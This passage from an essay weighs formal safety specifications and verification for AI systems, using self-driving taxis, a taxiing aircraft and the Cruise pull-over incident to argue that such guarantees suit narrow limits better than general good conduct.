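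The rule causes problems in other situations. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for taxis that stood in the road and blocked traffic, including emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. A car that waits on a railway crossing or beside a fire is also in danger. These cases need exceptions or a ranking, with the difficulties described above, but engineers still have good reason to make standing still the default after a collision.

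### Formal requirements for general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes formal safety guarantees for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. For the taxiing aircraft, these three would be the equations of motion, the recovery formula with its outer limit, and a reachability tool.

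Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification for a general system, and experience with cars gives them some support. Traffic has a written code, yet every formal verification paper in the survey by Mehdipour and colleagues checks only that some undesired outcome never happens. Most of these papers deal with following another vehicle or with keeping and changing lanes. According to the survey, this is because the behaviour of other road users and the full set of traffic rules are both hard to formalise. An assistant that gives advice or writes software has no comparable code, and nobody has a measure of harm equivalent to cross-track error.

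A supporter can answer that a specification can be useful without being complete. For example, the outer limit D keeps an aircraft on the pavement without defining good taxiing. Researchers have also translated parts of German motorway law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into temporal logic, in one case using court decisions. Reviewers can also criticise a written model before an accident, for instance by asking where the injured person is when the rule says "after a side impact, pull over".

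The best objection is that the reviewer has to think of the question. A proof that the Cruise taxi always reached the outermost lane would have been correct in a model that left out the woman under the car, and it would have covered the manoeuvre that dragged her.

The case for formal requirements is therefore much stronger for narrow limits than for general good conduct. Engineers could probably specify which commands an AI system may send to the valves of a chemical plant, because they can measure the commands and know from the plant's physics which ones are dangerous. They couldn't yet specify "don't mislead the user" this way, because no one knows what quantity a program should measure to check it.
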